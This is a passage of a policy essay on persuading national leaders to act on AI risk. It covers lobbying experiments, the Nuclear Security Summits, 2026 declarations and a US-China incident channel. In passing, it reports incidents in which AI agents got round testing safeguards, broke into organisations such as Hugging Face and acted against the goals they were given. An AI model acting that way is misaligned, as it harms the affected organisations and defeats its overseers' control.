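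In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) then ran four experiments with lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. They found no sign that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. In the experiment most like Zelizer's earlier study, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues gave some of the 81 legislators the same information that a caucus staffer gave to others. Support among those assigned to the campaigner was 1.2 points lower than in the control group. The margin of error includes a gain of about 3 points but excludes the 5-point gain found in the earlier study.

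In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed legislators information and asked them to post their support on Twitter, but hardly any did. In the last experiment, nobody in either group posted, so we can't tell whether the message was useless or legislators always ignore such requests.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a neutral staffer more than a lobbyist. This is plausible, but their evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. The staffer raised support by an estimated 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the result could easily be chance. The raw difference was more than 10 points, mostly because the staffer happened to get some of the more popular bills. The case for the neutral messenger therefore depends heavily on Zelizer's earlier experiment.

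Pressure from voters seems to have more effect. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. A phone bank then rang residents and offered to connect them directly to their legislator. The chosen legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than the others.

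The experiment closest to briefing a national leader involved Brazilian mayors, who can also order officials to act. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports that mayors in one part of the study were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their minds when they heard them. In another part, with 1,818 municipalities, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Informing a mayor about the letters made the municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send them.

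| Experiment | Officials | What they received | Change in support or use, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | 76 state legislators | Briefing in person by a caucus staffer | +5 |
| Camp and colleagues, 2016, veterans' bills | 81 state legislators | The same briefing by a campaigner or by a staffer | −1.2 (campaigner), +4.0 (staffer); neither distinguishable from zero |
| Camp and colleagues, 2016, education | 210 state legislators | Report by email | −1.4, not distinguishable from zero |
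| Camp and colleagues, 2017, education | 206 state legislators | Report by email and post | −0.9, not distinguishable from zero |
| Camp and colleagues, 2018, education | 196 state legislators | Email from a trade association's president | 0.0 |
| Bergan and Cole | Michigan legislators | Calls from constituents | +12 |
| Hjort and co-authors | Mayors of 1,818 municipalities | Session on tax reminder letters | +10 |

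These experiments differed in several ways, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. The Brazilian mayors heard about a cheap measure that would bring in money and that researchers had already shown to work. Zelizer's legislators heard from someone inside the institution who wanted nothing from them. The college lobbyists sent emails and had an obvious interest in the outcome. The setting may matter too. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and co-authors in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by meeting them in the capitol.

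None of this transfers directly to a head of state. Zelizer's legislators worked part-time with little staff support, and a one-page report may have been the best information they had on a bill. Zelizer himself doubts that such a report would change US senators' positions on a prominent issue like Obamacare. A president has departments to supply information, and some of them will disagree with the visitor. The Brazilian mayors are a better comparison, but AI policy has no equivalent of the tax letter, which is cheap and has a proven benefit to the politician who adopts it. Cosponsoring a bill or posting a message is also far easier than setting up and funding an office.

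The experiments suggest that a government should start with leaders who are already sympathetic and send a briefer who has no interests of their own to promote. Zelizer also found that briefings and cues from colleagues reinforced each other, which is a modest reason to involve other leaders. These are reasonable guesses, and a government could test them on deputy ministers before briefing a president.

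Some groups that brief politicians on AI publish their own counts of these briefings. ControlAI, a British campaign group, gives its count in the title of *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). The figure is self-reported and covers only meetings. It can't show how many lawmakers changed their minds because of a meeting, which would require a comparison with similar lawmakers whom the group did not brief.

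### Rishi Sunak and the British institute

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, is probably the best case for engaging a leader directly. During 2023 he took up AI safety personally, and by the end of the year his government had an AI safety institute. From the order of events, we can separate some of what he caused from what was already happening.

In March 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In April it promised the taskforce an initial £100 million. The stated aims were mostly to build British capability and spread safe use of the technology through the economy and public services.

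On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the statement afterwards, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". In June he announced an international summit on AI safety and said the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently published an essay warning against a race to build "God-like AI", became chairman of the taskforce and reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary.

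By September the body was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and focused on the dangers of the most capable models. Britain was already promoting its summit at that month's UN General Assembly, as The Independent's *AI is on the world's mind* reported. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the summit at Bletchley Park.

The taskforce and its first £100 million came before the Downing Street meeting, but their purpose changed afterwards. Money meant largely for British competitiveness instead paid for a team that tests other countries' models for dangerous abilities. Hogarth wrote that his department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived, so the original plan alone would not have produced such a team in those few months. Under a less interested prime minister, the taskforce might well have spent most of the money on computing power and chatbots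 for public services.

Sunak's interest probably also explains the summit and the speed, because a junior minister could not easily have got three rival companies to promise access to their models within weeks. It is much less clear how much of that interest came from briefings, since ChatGPT was a few months old, GPT-4 had come out in March, and well-known scientists were signing public letters about the danger. Sunak was also already keen on technology and wanted Britain to lead in something. The company chiefs may have persuaded him, or he may have invited them because he was already persuaded. British government files normally open after twenty years, so officials' notes for that meeting should settle some of this in the 2040s.

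The institute outlasted Sunak's election defeat in July 2024, which suggests that it was more than his personal project. But his interest turned into capacity partly because Britain had advantages that most partner countries lack, including Google DeepMind's headquarters in London and enough money to hire researchers comparable to DeepMind's.

### Whether briefings or incidents moved leaders in 2026

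Many more leaders seemed to be paying attention to AI in 2026. Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries had mentioned it at the General Assembly in September, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. This looks like a great success for those who had been briefing governments, but the count needs checking before anyone looks for the cause of the increase.

Other counts differ. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said in his closing speech that 128 delegations had raised AI, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The next day his spokesperson gave a preliminary figure of more than 60 per cent of speakers, and Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) cited an analysis that found 122 countries had mentioned it. For 2023, The Independent counted more than 20 speakers who mentioned AI, while Digital Watch's *AI and Digital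 @ UNGA 78* found it in 39 speeches.

| Year | Countries or speakers mentioning AI | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | Gill, in Goldberg; The Independent |
| 2022 | 5 | Rahman, in Xinhua |
| 2023 | More than 20, or 39 | The Independent; Digital Watch |
| 2025 | Close to 50 | Gill, in Goldberg |
| 2026 | 122, 128 or 135 | Anews; Rahman, in Xinhua; Gill, in Goldberg |

Two counts of the same 2023 speeches differ by almost a factor of two, so a change of method could explain some of the rise since 2025, though probably not all of it. Rahman also said that more delegations had spoken about AI than about climate change, which contradicts his spokesperson's statement that nearly three-quarters of speakers had raised climate change.

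Slodkowski put the number of world leaders in New York at nearly 130, but 194 delegations spoke, so ministers and diplomats gave many of the speeches.

Leaders who mention AI also aren't necessarily worried about its safety. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* said that 135 leaders had "raised concerns", but Gill had said only that they mentioned AI, including its risks. As Global Times reported, Trump mentioned AI to reject what he called a "globalist scheme" to control it. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was worried that it would widen inequality. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attacked the power of a few technology companies. Trump, Lee, Lula and Macron would all count towards the 135, although they wanted quite different things.

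The counts rose sharply twice. After 2022 they went from five to between 20 and 39, which Digital Watch attributes mainly to the launch of ChatGPT. After 2025 they more than doubled, following a summer in which AI agents broke into real organisations. People had been briefing governments throughout, including the Harris brothers since 2021. Briefings are therefore a poor explanation for the two jumps, unless they also increased sharply.

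The most visible briefing also came too late to influence the most prominent speeches. Trump, Macron, Lula and Lee spoke on Tuesday 22 September, and the company chiefs addressed the Security Council the next day. Some later speakers may have added a line because of that briefing, but most governments write these speeches well in advance.

The same test makes the June break-in at the Australian government's health statistics website a less likely cause of the speeches. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it only on that Wednesday, according to Geo News, so the speeches of the day before can't have been a reaction to his announcement. The attack on Hugging Face is a much better candidate, since it had been public knowledge since July.

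Gill named the incidents as the reason for the Bridgetown summit. He told Goldberg that concern had been rising because AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them, and he did not credit any briefing. A UN official promoting a summit will naturally mention the most dramatic reason for it, but this is still direct testimony from someone who helped organise it.

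The incidents were therefore probably a larger cause of the attention than the briefings, but other events in the same weeks contributed too. People inside the AI industry were calling for slower development, and Washington and Beijing were discussing AI. Briefings may have influenced how leaders interpreted the incidents. The UN's scientific panel published its explanation of the Hugging Face attack just as the Assembly opened, and Delangue, whose company was the victim, spoke at the Security Council. Few presidents would have understood without help what it meant that the agents had coordinated with one another. Trump had access to the same news and advice as Guterres but came to the opposite conclusion, so neither incidents nor briefings are enough on their own to determine what a leader concludes.

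Researchers could get better evidence from the speeches, which are public, by counting how many refer to a particular incident, how many repeat phrases from briefing papers, and how many only praise AI's potential. Interviews with the officials who drafted the speeches would also help, if they take place before memories fade. Comparing countries that suffered an attack with countries that didn't would be more convincing in principle, but there are still too few known cases.

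A government could also run a randomised trial. Embassies can't brief every leader in the same month, so the foreign ministry could draw lots to decide which leaders to brief first, and check a year later how many governments in each group had named a responsible office. Suppose that 10 per cent would do so without a briefing. With 40 countries in each group, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 35 per cent, which would be a very large effect. Detecting a rise to 20 per cent, the same size of effect as among the Brazilian mayors, would take about 200 countries in each group, which is more than the UN's entire membership of 193.

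Trials would work better on ministers and senior officials, because there are thousands of them. For heads of state, an embassy can at least record before each meeting what the host government already plans to do about AI, then compare those plans with what the government has done a year later.

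## Getting leaders to make specific commitments

A leader who mentions AI in a speech hasn't promised to do anything about it, so an official who wants more than a mention has to obtain a national commitment. The best-documented attempt to collect such commitments from many leaders at once was about nuclear material, and it produced enough of them to show which kinds governments keep.

### How the Nuclear Security Summits worked

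Barack Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to make it harder for terrorists to obtain highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials for a nuclear bomb. Leaders met in Washington in April 2010, in Seoul in 2012, in The Hague in 2014 and in Washington again in 2016. Forty-seven countries attended the first summit and endorsed the goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years.

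Officials known as sherpas prepared each summit months ahead. They negotiated a communiqué that every participant had to accept, so it was full of phrases such as "as appropriate" and "as soon as possible". The organisers also encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific step that their own country would take or had recently taken. Other countries did not have to agree to it. The leader or a senior official announced it in front of the other delegations and the press, knowing that they might ask about it when everyone met again in two years.

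From 2012, groups of countries could make joint commitments, called "gift baskets". Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, count 13 in Seoul and 14 in The Hague, with between three and 35 signatories each. One group set out technical projects for producing medical isotopes without highly enriched uranium, while others mostly described work their members were already doing elsewhere.

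House gifts avoided two obstacles that AI diplomats also face. A reluctant country could weaken the communiqué but not another country's house gift, and no gift needed a new treaty, which Obama would have struggled to get through the US Senate. Climate negotiators also relied on voluntary national pledges in Paris in 2015, but they added detailed monitoring and reporting, which the nuclear summits never had.

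Ukraine's commitment is probably the best example. In 2010 it promised to give up half of its highly enriched uranium by the end of the year and the rest by the Seoul summit. By December it had given up 50 kilograms of fresh fuel and 56 kilograms of spent fuel. In September 2011 the United States formally agreed to provide money and expertise, including a new research facility, which both sides expected to cost more than $60 million. The uranium was gone by the time Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so nobody could steal it during the upheaval.

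By the end of the summit series, participants had recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Cann and her co-authors also report that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015. Davenport (*The Nuclear Security Summits*, 2018) credits the house gifts and gift baskets with some of the most tangible improvements of the process.

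### How much the 80 per cent figure proves

Advocates of leader-level pledges often quote a figure from an earlier count. In *The Nuclear Security Summit*, Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012) examined more than 60 commitments that 30 countries had made in 2010. They judged that by February 2012, a month before the Seoul summit, the countries had completed about 80 per cent of them, a high rate for promises with no legal force.

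In 2016, though, Cann and her co-authors put the share completed by Seoul at more than 90 per cent. Both figures could be right if governments finished six or seven pledges in the last few weeks, which is quite possible with a summit approaching. Or the later count may have been more generous. The two organisations that published both reports campaign for stronger nuclear security, so they had some reason to want the summits to look productive, although the 2012 report does discuss unfinished work country by country.

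A bigger problem is that some of the promises were very easy to keep, and a government that wants a good score can promise what it has already done. Chile got credit for giving up all 18 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium, but it had shipped the material out before the summit began. Britain promised to ratify a treaty against nuclear terrorism that it had already ratified in September 2009. The United States and Russia promised to sign a protocol on disposing of plutonium, and their foreign ministers signed it at the summit.

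The count also leaves out some failures. Belarus promised to return all its highly enriched uranium to Russia before the Seoul summit and then reneged, but the promise wasn't among the published pledges from 2010. Seventeen of the 47 governments had no pledge on the published lists, though some may have made promises in statements they kept private.

Comparing treaty ratifications by participants and other countries gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the summit. Between the 2010 summit and early 2012, 19 countries ratified an important amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. Nearly half of them, so presumably nine, had attended the summit. That is 19 per cent of the 47 participants, compared with 7 per cent of the roughly 145 other countries. But Obama had invited countries for which nuclear security mattered more, so they would probably have ratified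 more often anyway. Only Argentina, Germany and Britain were acting on a published pledge, and Britain ratified in the same month as the summit, so its preparations must have been well advanced.

The summits' main effect was probably to make governments do sooner what they already intended to do. Cann and her co-authors say the summits sped up the return of nuclear material to the countries that had supplied it, which was already a long-standing goal. Acting sooner can matter a great deal, as it did in Ukraine, though it is a smaller effect than advocates sometimes claim.

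Reporting was another weakness. At an early planning meeting for the Seoul summit, governments rejected a common template for reporting on their promises. More than 90 per cent of participants submitted progress reports in 2012 and again in 2014, which was unusually open for such a secretive field, but the reports differed so much in structure and quality that outsiders could not easily compare them.

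Some of the countries that mattered most also avoided the most demanding joint commitment. In 2014, 35 countries promised to bring their rules into line with international guidelines on nuclear security and to invite outside reviews. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign. Russia, which has the world's largest stock of highly enriched uranium, then stayed away from the final summit in 2016. Once the summits ended, leaders who had not kept their promises no longer had to face the others.

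### A declaration that led to plans without budgets

In September 2016 the UN General Assembly held a high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the drugs that used to kill them. All 193 member states adopted a declaration in which they pledged to develop national action plans.

Most countries did write a plan, and by 2023 the World Health Organization counted 178 that had one. But in its 2022 survey, only about 11 per cent of countries, or around twenty, had set aside money for the plan in the national budget. Health ministers had already agreed in 2015 to have plans ready by 2017, so even the writing of the plans can't be credited entirely to the leaders' declaration. In 2024 governments met again and set a target for at least 60 per cent of countries to have funded plans by 2030.

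The comparison is a little unfair, because removing uranium from a few buildings is much easier than changing how doctors and farmers use medicines. But building AI safety capacity is more like fighting drug resistance. A country has kept its promise for good once the uranium is gone, whereas a response team or testing unit needs salaries every year. Expecting AI pledges to match the nuclear pledges' 80 per cent success rate is therefore probably too optimistic.

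### A checklist for a leader's promise

These two cases suggest five things to look for in a leader's promise:

- **A named act.** Outsiders can tell whether Ukraine still has its uranium. They can't tell whether it has "strengthened nuclear security", and for that reason Cann and her co-authors did not even try to track the 2010 communiqué.
- **An owner who can carry it out.** The Obama administration promised to speed up ratification of two treaties and sent Congress the necessary legislation in April 2011. Congress had not passed it by early 2012. The White House had made a promise that depended on someone else.
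- **A date.** Ukraine had two, and the first came within nine months, early enough for others to notice a delay.
- **Money.** Most countries that wrote a plan on drug resistance had no budget for it.
- **A review.** Somebody has to ask about the promise later, preferably in front of people whose opinion the leader cares about.

The checklist can't catch promises to do what a government has already done, because Chile's promise would pass easily. A negotiator therefore also has to ask what the government was going to do anyway. A high score also doesn't mean that the promised act is worthwhile. The American and Russian promise to sign the plutonium protocol specified a precise act, two foreign ministers responsible for it and a fixed day, and they kept it. The agreement required each country to dispose of 34 tons of plutonium, but Russia suspended it in October 2016, before the disposal had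 properly begun.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal on frontier AI. The appeal, given in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. Støre also gave the concerns of AI company representatives as a reason for the initiative, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), so industry warnings seem to have played some part alongside the incidents.

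The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. Three of the others were foreign ministers. HeadTopics reported that 32 states and the Commission had signed by late November.

The signatories make three requests:

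- that companies develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation;
- that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
- that UN members build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

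These requests are sensible, but no signatory promises to do anything specific. In most of them, governments call on governments to act. The request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, although only a government can make testing mandatory. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) pointed out that the leaders do not define the thresholds or set up the institution, and that governments would still have to negotiate both. The Call has no deadline, no budget and no arrangement for checking progress.

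Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the whole approach was too slow because a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate. He said the European Union and the US government could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and he wanted company heads to face prison and their firms to face fines in the billions. These penalties may be harsher than a court would accept, but his criticism of the Commission is fair. Von der Leyen, who signed a request for safeguards, leads an institution that enforces AI law, so she could have promised an inspection or an enforcement decision by a certain date.

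Other signatories also had something specific to offer. The United Arab Emirates, which hosts large data centres, could open one to outside inspection. Kenya could name the office that receives reports of AI incidents, and Norway could pay for another country's response team. In 2010, 30 countries made a little over two pledges each. If the 32 states behind the Call did the same and kept 80 per cent of their pledges, they would complete about fifty. They would have done some of these anyway, and they would probably keep a smaller share of the pledges that need money every year. Even so, twenty new and useful actions would be much better than another signature.

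The Call still has some use. Diplomats in 32 countries can quote it when they ask their finance ministries for money, and other leaders can still sign it. Stubb and Støre could ask each new signatory to bring a pledge. The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park and reached New Delhi in February 2026, could serve as deadlines.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The American and Chinese absences matter most because of the companies based there. Britain's absence is odd because it has the best-funded AI safety institute in the world. Its signature would have added a government that can carry out the independent testing the others are calling for.

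### Paris and Bridgetown

Seven weeks later France started its own initiative, the Paris Call for AI Security, which Macron launched at a summit on 9 November. This time AI developers signed alongside governments. HeadTopics reported that 17 states and 10 developers had signed. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

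Commitments from AI companies are worth having because developers can change their models without waiting for a law. But these promises need the same scrutiny as governments' promises, because a developer can sign a principle it already claims to follow, much as Chile promised to give up uranium that had already left the country.

Macron also argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets. This is the most promising idea in any of the three initiatives, because a company that ignored the principles would lose customers. But companies sell AI in France largely under common European rules, so Macron would need the Commission and other EU governments to agree to the condition. A useful national commitment would be narrower. For example, France could commit its ministries to buying AI only from developers that have accepted independent testing,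 starting on a specific date.

Guterres and Mottley issued an appeal on 23 November at the end of their AI safety summit in Bridgetown. Guterres worded it in two ways that day. According to dpa-AFX, he told reporters he was asking member states "to begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks. In Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, he asks them to "develop within the next year" a framework backed by independent oversight. If governments held four meetings by November 2027 but agreed on nothing, they would have done what he asked in the first version but not the second.

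Under the proposed framework, as Guterres described it, countries would keep their own systems but use comparable assessments and common terms, and share lessons from serious incidents (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). It would not be a treaty or a regulation. In theory, countries could realistically negotiate this in a year.

It is less clear who will negotiate. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that it was still undecided which countries would formally join the appeal. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and governments had not yet selected his successor, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. Guterres cannot bind his successor, who may well have other priorities.

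The appeal also had no firm funding. Guterres wants initial pledges of about $3 billion for a proposed UN fund, but he and Mottley named no donors. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, although the United States had planned to send a senior diplomat and Chinese experts were due to attend.

Mottley herself made the most specific proposal at Bridgetown, which was that Barbados should buy an AI system only if it can switch the system off. She also wanted an AI laboratory to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. That would probably require a new law and a court able to enforce it abroad, but her government could write the off switch into its next contract. The switch would not stop attacks by foreign agents that Barbados had not bought. Requiring it would still be a real national commitment, and other small countries could copy the clause.

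Here is how the main texts score on the checklist, with Ukraine's promise for comparison:

| Text | Act | Owner | Date | Money | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2010 | Give up all highly enriched uranium | Ukrainian government | Seoul summit, 2012 | American aid, expected to exceed $60 million | Seoul summit |
| Antimicrobial resistance, 2016 | Develop a national plan | Each government | 2017, under the earlier agreement | None in most countries | World Health Organization survey |
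| Call for Control, 2026 | Coordinate standards; explore a new institution | None | None | None | None |
| Bridgetown, 2026 | Discuss or develop a framework | None confirmed | November 2027, in one version | None firm | None announced |
| United States and China, September 2026 | Hold talks; set up an incident channel | A named senior official on each side | November 2026 for the talks; none for the channel | None announced | Leaders' next meeting |

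### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US-China agreement scores better than the Call for Control or the Bridgetown appeal, although it is much narrower. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting helped bring AI into a more practical framework for talks between the two countries. Xi's visit to Washington in September then produced a more definite result.

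Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the White House's list of results. The United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology artificial intelligence throughout. This small difference suggests that the two governments can understand even an agreed list of results slightly differently.

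In Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry says that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would establish the dialogue as part of their existing trade talks and had already held a first session. This puts two senior officials who already meet regularly in charge of the dialogue. But AI safety talks now depend on trade negotiations, so a tariff dispute could delay both.

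The channel's purpose is still unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent mentioned possible protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups.

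In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own big AI developers tell it when something goes badly wrong. After that, the two sides would need a shared rule for which incidents are grave enough to pass on, and probably technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. His colleague Melanie Sisson added that news of an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

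Triolo's first step is the hard one in the United States, because requiring companies to report may take an act of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and one researcher quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thought Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised. Like Obama with the two nuclear treaties, Trump may have made a promise he can't keep on his own.

### What had come of it by Shenzhen

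Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the Chinese account, both sides promised greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and Washington had not yet published its account.

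Press reports on the summit did not mention a second session of the dialogue or a working incident channel. The dialogue had until the end of the month, so that was not yet a broken promise. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced American chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

The same two leaders' Board of Trade took six months to go from charter to first meeting. They chartered it in May, and the White House announced in September that it was operating. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that it first met on 13 November, by video. At that pace the AI channel would start work in about March 2027, and it is harder to set up because the two sides have to decide what counts as an incident.

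Several American specialists had expected little. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University hoped that each country would at least explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. By that standard, a single candid meeting would be a success, though outsiders would find it very hard to check how candid it had been.

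### Why two leaders might matter more than thirty

The main reason to concentrate on Trump and Xi is that nearly all frontier AI comes from companies in the United States and China, so these two leaders could require reports from developers and order a company to stop a dangerous test. They are also the two leaders most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call from Washington might prevent retaliation, which more signatures on the Call for Control could not do.

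The nuclear figures support the same conclusion. The 2010 plutonium protocol between two governments covered 34 tons on each side, or 68 in total. The whole series of summits, which involved more than fifty countries by the end, recovered or eliminated a little over 1.5 tonnes. On paper, the protocol covered more than forty times as much material.

It was also the agreement that collapsed. When relations between the two countries broke down, no third party could keep it going, whereas the uranium removed from Chile and Ukraine stayed out of those countries. An AI channel between Washington and Beijing would have the same weakness. It depends heavily on the two leaders, and Trump has two years left in office.

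After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His lack of interest in a slowdown makes a joint limit on AI development very unlikely while he is president. An incident channel is still possible, since rivals can want to avoid accidents while they race.

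For governments other than the United States and China, the two approaches compete less than they seem to. Norwegian or Kenyan diplomats have little influence over what Trump and Xi agree to, but they can get a pledge from their own leader. They could also ask the two powers to extend their channel to other countries, so that each informs any country whose systems an AI agent has entered. Nothing Washington and Beijing have announced would require the United States to tell Australia about a break-in like the one in June.

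## Choosing a forum

Almost every forum now has AI on its agenda, so an official should choose one by what its members can do together after the meeting. The US and China both belong to the G20 group of large economies, so Australia could use that forum to ask to be included in the US-China incident channel. But the G20 has no permanent staff or laboratory. For help with testing AI models, Australia would do better in the international network of AI safety institutes, which China has not joined.

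In the table, "capacity delivered" means something a government could use afterwards, such as a test method or trained staff.

| Forum | Members | US and China | Safety mandate | Staff and money | Capacity delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | 28 countries and the EU in 2023; 88 endorsers in 2026 | Both | Main subject in 2023, one of several by 2026 | Each host pays | Helped to launch the institutes' network and the International AI Safety Report |
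| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | US | Voluntary code for developers; child safety | Host's officials | A reporting system for companies |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | General principles | Host's officials | None beyond the principles |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | US | Principles and incident definitions | Permanent secretariat | A shared way to classify incidents |
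| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | US | Methods for testing advanced AI | Members' own staff; Britain coordinates | Three joint tests, one guide |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Experts from both | Evidence, no recommendations | UN support; three-year remit | A first report |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Both, the US at working level | One of four themes | UN support; one more session planned | None beyond discussion |
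| ASEAN AI Safety Network | South-East Asian states | Neither | Regional cooperation on AI safety | Depends on members | Too new to judge |
| African Union | 55 African states | Neither | Part of a wider development strategy | Permanent commission, partly donor-funded | A continental strategy |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | US | Supply-chain security | US State Department | A pilot project on tracking shipments |
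| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founders | China | "Beneficial, safe and fair" civilian AI | Secretariat in Shanghai; members' fees and donations | None yet; China has promised training places |

Only the network of AI safety institutes has a published record of joint model testing. The forums that include both the United States and China mostly produce texts.

### How the AI summits changed

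The summit series is the best test of what a forum can do, because it began with severe risks as its main subject and there have now been four summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. All the signatories accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but none promised any specific action in the declaration.

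In Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, also agreed on a statement of intent about cooperation between their safety institutes, and several AI companies made safety commitments.

France called the next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to jobs, public services and investment. Macron used it to announce €109 billion of planned spending on AI in France. About sixty governments, including China's, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and warned against heavy regulation. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

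India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, regained the support of the United States and Britain. Its declaration had 88 endorsers, about three times as many as Bletchley's, but contained only voluntary measures. Much of it was about widening access to AI, training people to use it and promoting economic growth.

Inviting more countries may explain some of this change. A country with no frontier developer can gain more from cheap access to AI than from an agreement about how other people test it. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that in written submissions before the UN's dialogue on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. But the summits had already moved towards investment at the Paris summit, a year before New Delhi. By then, Trump had returned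 to office and France was competing for data centres. Politics in the richest countries probably did more to change the agenda than the inclusion of poorer ones.

Most of the lasting results came from the first two summits. The United States and Britain announced safety institutes around the Bletchley meeting. Governments there also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its second edition came out in February 2026. The institutes launched their network six months after the Seoul summit, and their *Mission statement* (2024) describes it as building on the statement of intent from that summit.

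The British institute grew out of an earlier taskforce, so it can't be credited entirely to the summits. The network is a stronger example of what the summits achieved, because it is hard to see who else would have brought the institutes together so quickly. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and campaign groups, calls the network one of the most tangible innovations of the summit series in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). She wants governments to link the network's work to the UN panel's.

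### What the network of institutes has done

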